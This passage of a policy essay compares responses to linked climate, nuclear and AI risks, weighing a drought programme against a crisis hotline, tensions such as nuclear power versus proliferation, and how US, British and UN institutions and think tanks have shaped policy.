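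Foresight, in which officials work through several imagined futures, appears in most of these proposals and does not depend on a causal link among the three risks. It costs little, but its supporters have trouble showing that it works, because nobody can rerun a crisis without the exercise. A government could at least record its planners' expectations and check them later.

The federation's plan relies on several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. This works much better if the layers fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the five pillars misses 30 per cent of dangerous failures. About 0.24 per cent would then get past all five (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the federation says none of the pillars can work without government expertise. If there is a 10 per cent chance that budget cuts have ruined that expertise, and each pillar then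 misses 90 per cent of failures, the average share that gets through rises to about 6 per cent. Nearly all of this roughly 25-fold increase comes from the weakness the pillars share. A government with limited money should probably protect its technical staff before it starts a sixth programme.

### A drought programme or a crisis hotline

The best policy can depend on how strongly two risks are linked, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon, and climate stress accounts for a tenth of that chance, or 0.1 percentage points. A programme of irrigation, grain reserves and flood defences removes a fifth of the stress. If the risk falls in proportion, the programme cuts the yearly chance of nuclear use by 0.02 percentage points. A crisis hotline between rival leaders cuts the whole risk by 5 per cent, or 0.05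 percentage points, whatever started the crisis. A government that cared only about preventing nuclear use should choose the hotline.

If climate stress instead accounts for 30 per cent of the chance, the same programme would cut that chance by 0.06 points, more than the hotline would. The two measures are equally good when climate's share is 25 per cent. Two analysts could therefore agree on how well both measures work and still give opposite advice, because one puts climate's share at 10 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

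Research on conflict gives little reason to choose the higher figure. The earlier rough calculation about warming and civil conflict put climate's share of the nuclear risk at about 2.4 per cent. At that level, the programme would do only a tenth as much as the hotline to prevent nuclear use. However, the calculation covered only crises that grow out of civil conflict, so it left out other routes, such as a misunderstanding over a shared river or the exposure of Russian submarines in the Arctic.

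Climate measures also have benefits unrelated to nuclear risk. Suppose that nuclear use would kill 10 million people on average. With climate's share back at a tenth, the programme would prevent 2,000 expected nuclear deaths a year and the hotline 5,000. If the programme also saved 4,000 people a year from hunger and floods, it would save 6,000 in total, more than the hotline. But two-thirds of those lives would be saved from hunger and floods, so a development ministry could justify most of the spending without mentioning nuclear weapons.

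Cost could change the order again. A hotline is cheap, while irrigation and flood defences for a large river basin can cost billions of dollars. A government would rarely have to choose between them, because they would come from different budgets. The comparison matters more to a foundation or a small think tank that can afford to campaign for only one.

### Where the goals conflict

Nuclear power is the clearest case in which reducing one danger could increase another. Penrose reports advice from two BASIC focus groups with opposite emphases, without choosing between them. One group wanted rich countries to help poorer ones replace fossil fuels with sources that included nuclear power. The other told governments to weigh lower emissions against the danger of proliferation and to consider other kinds of energy where possible.

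The more sceptical group was concerned that building reactors in many countries would encourage reprocessing, which recovers usable material from spent fuel but also separates plutonium that a country can use in a bomb. More reactors will raise demand for uranium and may raise its price, which would make reprocessing more attractive relative to mining new uranium. The group considered reprocessing and uranium enrichment the most serious proliferation risks in nuclear power, and thought the reactors themselves much less dangerous.

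One compromise would be for a country to buy reactors and imported fuel but agree not to enrich or reprocess uranium. Its emissions would fall, and it would have fewer ways to make material for a bomb. Arms control specialists would probably consider this a good bargain. Energy ministers might not, because the country would depend on its supplier, and governments that have just escaped dependence on foreign gas may not want to depend on foreign uranium.

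In 2019, Werrell and Femia wanted their proposed coordinating body to look for unintended effects of climate policy, including nuclear proliferation. The need to catch such effects is one of the best reasons for specialists in different risks to work together. It doesn't depend on the disputed claim that warming leads to war, because climate negotiators can affect the spread of nuclear technology whether or not the climate itself affects nuclear danger.

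Their other example was geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Willis and colleagues list experimental versions of it among possible responses to climate change. Werrell and Femia warn that one country acting alone could disrupt water and food supplies elsewhere. Even if the technology worked well, a neighbour that had a bad monsoon afterwards might blame the country that used it.

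Goals can also conflict within a single risk. Willis and colleagues list several ways to limit a nuclear war, including reducing the number of weapons and "counterforce", which means destroying an enemy's weapons before they can do damage. But a country that fears counterforce has reason to build more weapons or fire them sooner. They were cataloguing options, not recommending them all, but a government that picked freely from their list could undo with one measure what it achieved with another.

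For AI, the main conflict is between openness and control. BASIC's group on AI wanted more transparency about training data and models, and a voice for developing countries in making the rules. The Federation of American Scientists wants to restrict the most dangerous abilities and give them first to trusted defenders. A hospital in a poor country may need this early access as badly as an American power company, but it is less likely to be trusted with it. The federation recognises that somebody must decide who counts as trusted, and suggests reviewing restrictions regularly so that they don't outlast their purpose.

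### What governments have done

The Biden administration came fairly close to the Council's position. The White House's *Interim National Security Strategic Guidance* of March 2021 stated that many of the biggest threats "respect no borders or walls" and called for collective action against them. The full strategy of October 2022 ranked climate change and pandemics equally with great-power competition, according to *Biden Emphasizes Climate Change, Pandemics Alongside China in New US Security Strategy* (2022).

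The second Trump administration has removed climate change from the annual threat assessment and cut the offices that studied long-term risks. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced that it would shrink from nearly 2,000 staff in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). It closed the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job, according to ODNI, was to produce a global trends report every four years. Sikorsky reports that it also gutted the office that covered climate and the environment.

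Officials and critics disagree about why the global trends report was ended. Gabbard's office said the 2025 draft broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda. Former officials told The New York Times that its warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. People outside government would need to read the draft to settle this.

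Whatever the motive, the closure affects more than climate policy, because long-range forecasting could also help with AI, disease and war. Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025) reported that ODNI also planned to move the work of its centres on biosecurity, cyber threats and foreign influence into other offices. This doesn't prove that the agencies have stopped watching those dangers, since a merger may remove duplication without losing expertise. But an administration that wanted to end only the work on climate change could have kept the forecasters and told them to leave climate out.

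The agencies now give AI much more attention, but not quite in the way the Federation of American Scientists recommends. The 2026 threat assessment covers AI's use in combat and its economic importance but leaves out disinformation, as Defense One noted. An official can see AI development as a race to win without accepting that AI itself might cause a catastrophe.

The administration has been more receptive to resilience. In June 2026 the White House (2026) published an "America First Resilience Strategy", which presents resilience as a way to deter adversaries and reduce "consequences in moments of crisis". President Trump had ordered a national resilience strategy in March 2025, as part of a plan to give states and local governments more responsibility for disasters. Stronger power grids and hospitals would help after a hurricane, a cyber attack or an epidemic. A government can therefore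 adopt resilience, one of the main common responses, while rejecting the Council's argument about climate and nuclear weapons.

Britain has gone further with the common list. It has published a national risk register since 2008, and the current version compares nearly 90 sudden dangers by likelihood and impact, from pandemics and power failures to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. The government treats climate change and AI mainly as "chronic" risks, slower problems that can make sudden ones worse, and published a separate analysis of 26 such risks in 2025. Planners can use the register to find needs that several emergencies share, such as temporary shelter or backup power, without deciding how the emergencies are linked. The register's main weakness is that the government estimates the likelihood of attacks over only two years and of most other dangers over five, so it provides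 little information about a catastrophe that becomes likely only in 2050.

The United Nations has mostly treated the three risks separately. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. The General Assembly has since set up one scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war and another on AI. With the IPCC, which dates from 1988, governments now have an international panel on each of the three risks. None of these panels is the climate security panel that Werrell and Femia wanted.

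UN members have been more willing to prepare for emergencies in general. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they asked the secretary-general to improve the response to "complex global shocks", whatever the cause. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a paper from the UN's disaster office (UNDRR), looked for the common drivers of global catastrophes and started from the idea that "human choices drive risk". Countries that disagree about climate security can still support this kind of work, because it doesn't require them to call climate change a threat to peace.

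### Influence or coincidence?

Think tanks like to point to policies that resemble their advice, and sometimes they deserve the credit. To show influence, though, they need evidence that the policy came after the advice, that the two share some unusual feature, and that the officials who wrote the policy used the advice.

The Council's 2020 proposal meets only the first of these conditions. The Biden administration's guidance came five months later and covered similar dangers, but COVID-19 had already convinced many officials that cross-border threats mattered, and Biden had campaigned on giving climate change more attention. Other think tanks also had similar ideas. Brookings' *The other 4+1* proposed a list for the new administration that included pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. The Council's most distinctive request was a single White House strategy for these risks, which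 the administration never published.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that its proposal to expand AI testing at the Commerce Department fits the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *Converging Risks* can't have influenced the Action Plan, which appeared ten months earlier, in July 2025. The federation had published a proposal for a national AI security centre in June 2025, but by then the administration had probably written most of the Action Plan. The administration had also received more than 10,000 public comments, and many of the commenters could claim some credit.

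RAND's assessment, by Willis and colleagues, had the most direct route to officials because the government paid for it. The funding shows how Congress influenced RAND's work, but not whether the assessment changed any policy. To show that it did, someone would have to find a plan or budget that officials altered because of it.

Germany's 2024 intelligence assessment of climate risk looks much like what Werrell and Femia had wanted national governments to produce. Sikorsky also mentions an Australian assessment that the government has not released, and urges other countries to fill the gap left by the United States. The German assessment came out the year before the American retreat, so the retreat can't explain it. The Center for Climate and Security may have had some influence in Berlin, but Germany had been promoting climate security at the UN since at least 2018 and had its own experts.

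Elections explain the changes in US policy better than any think tank report. The first Trump administration rescinded the climate security memorandum in March 2017, the Biden administration issued its guidance in March 2021, and the second Trump administration dropped climate change from the threat assessment in March 2025, each within about ten weeks of inauguration. A think tank may still influence a sympathetic president, especially if its proposals are ready when the new officials arrive. The Council planned for the first 100 days, evidently for this reason.
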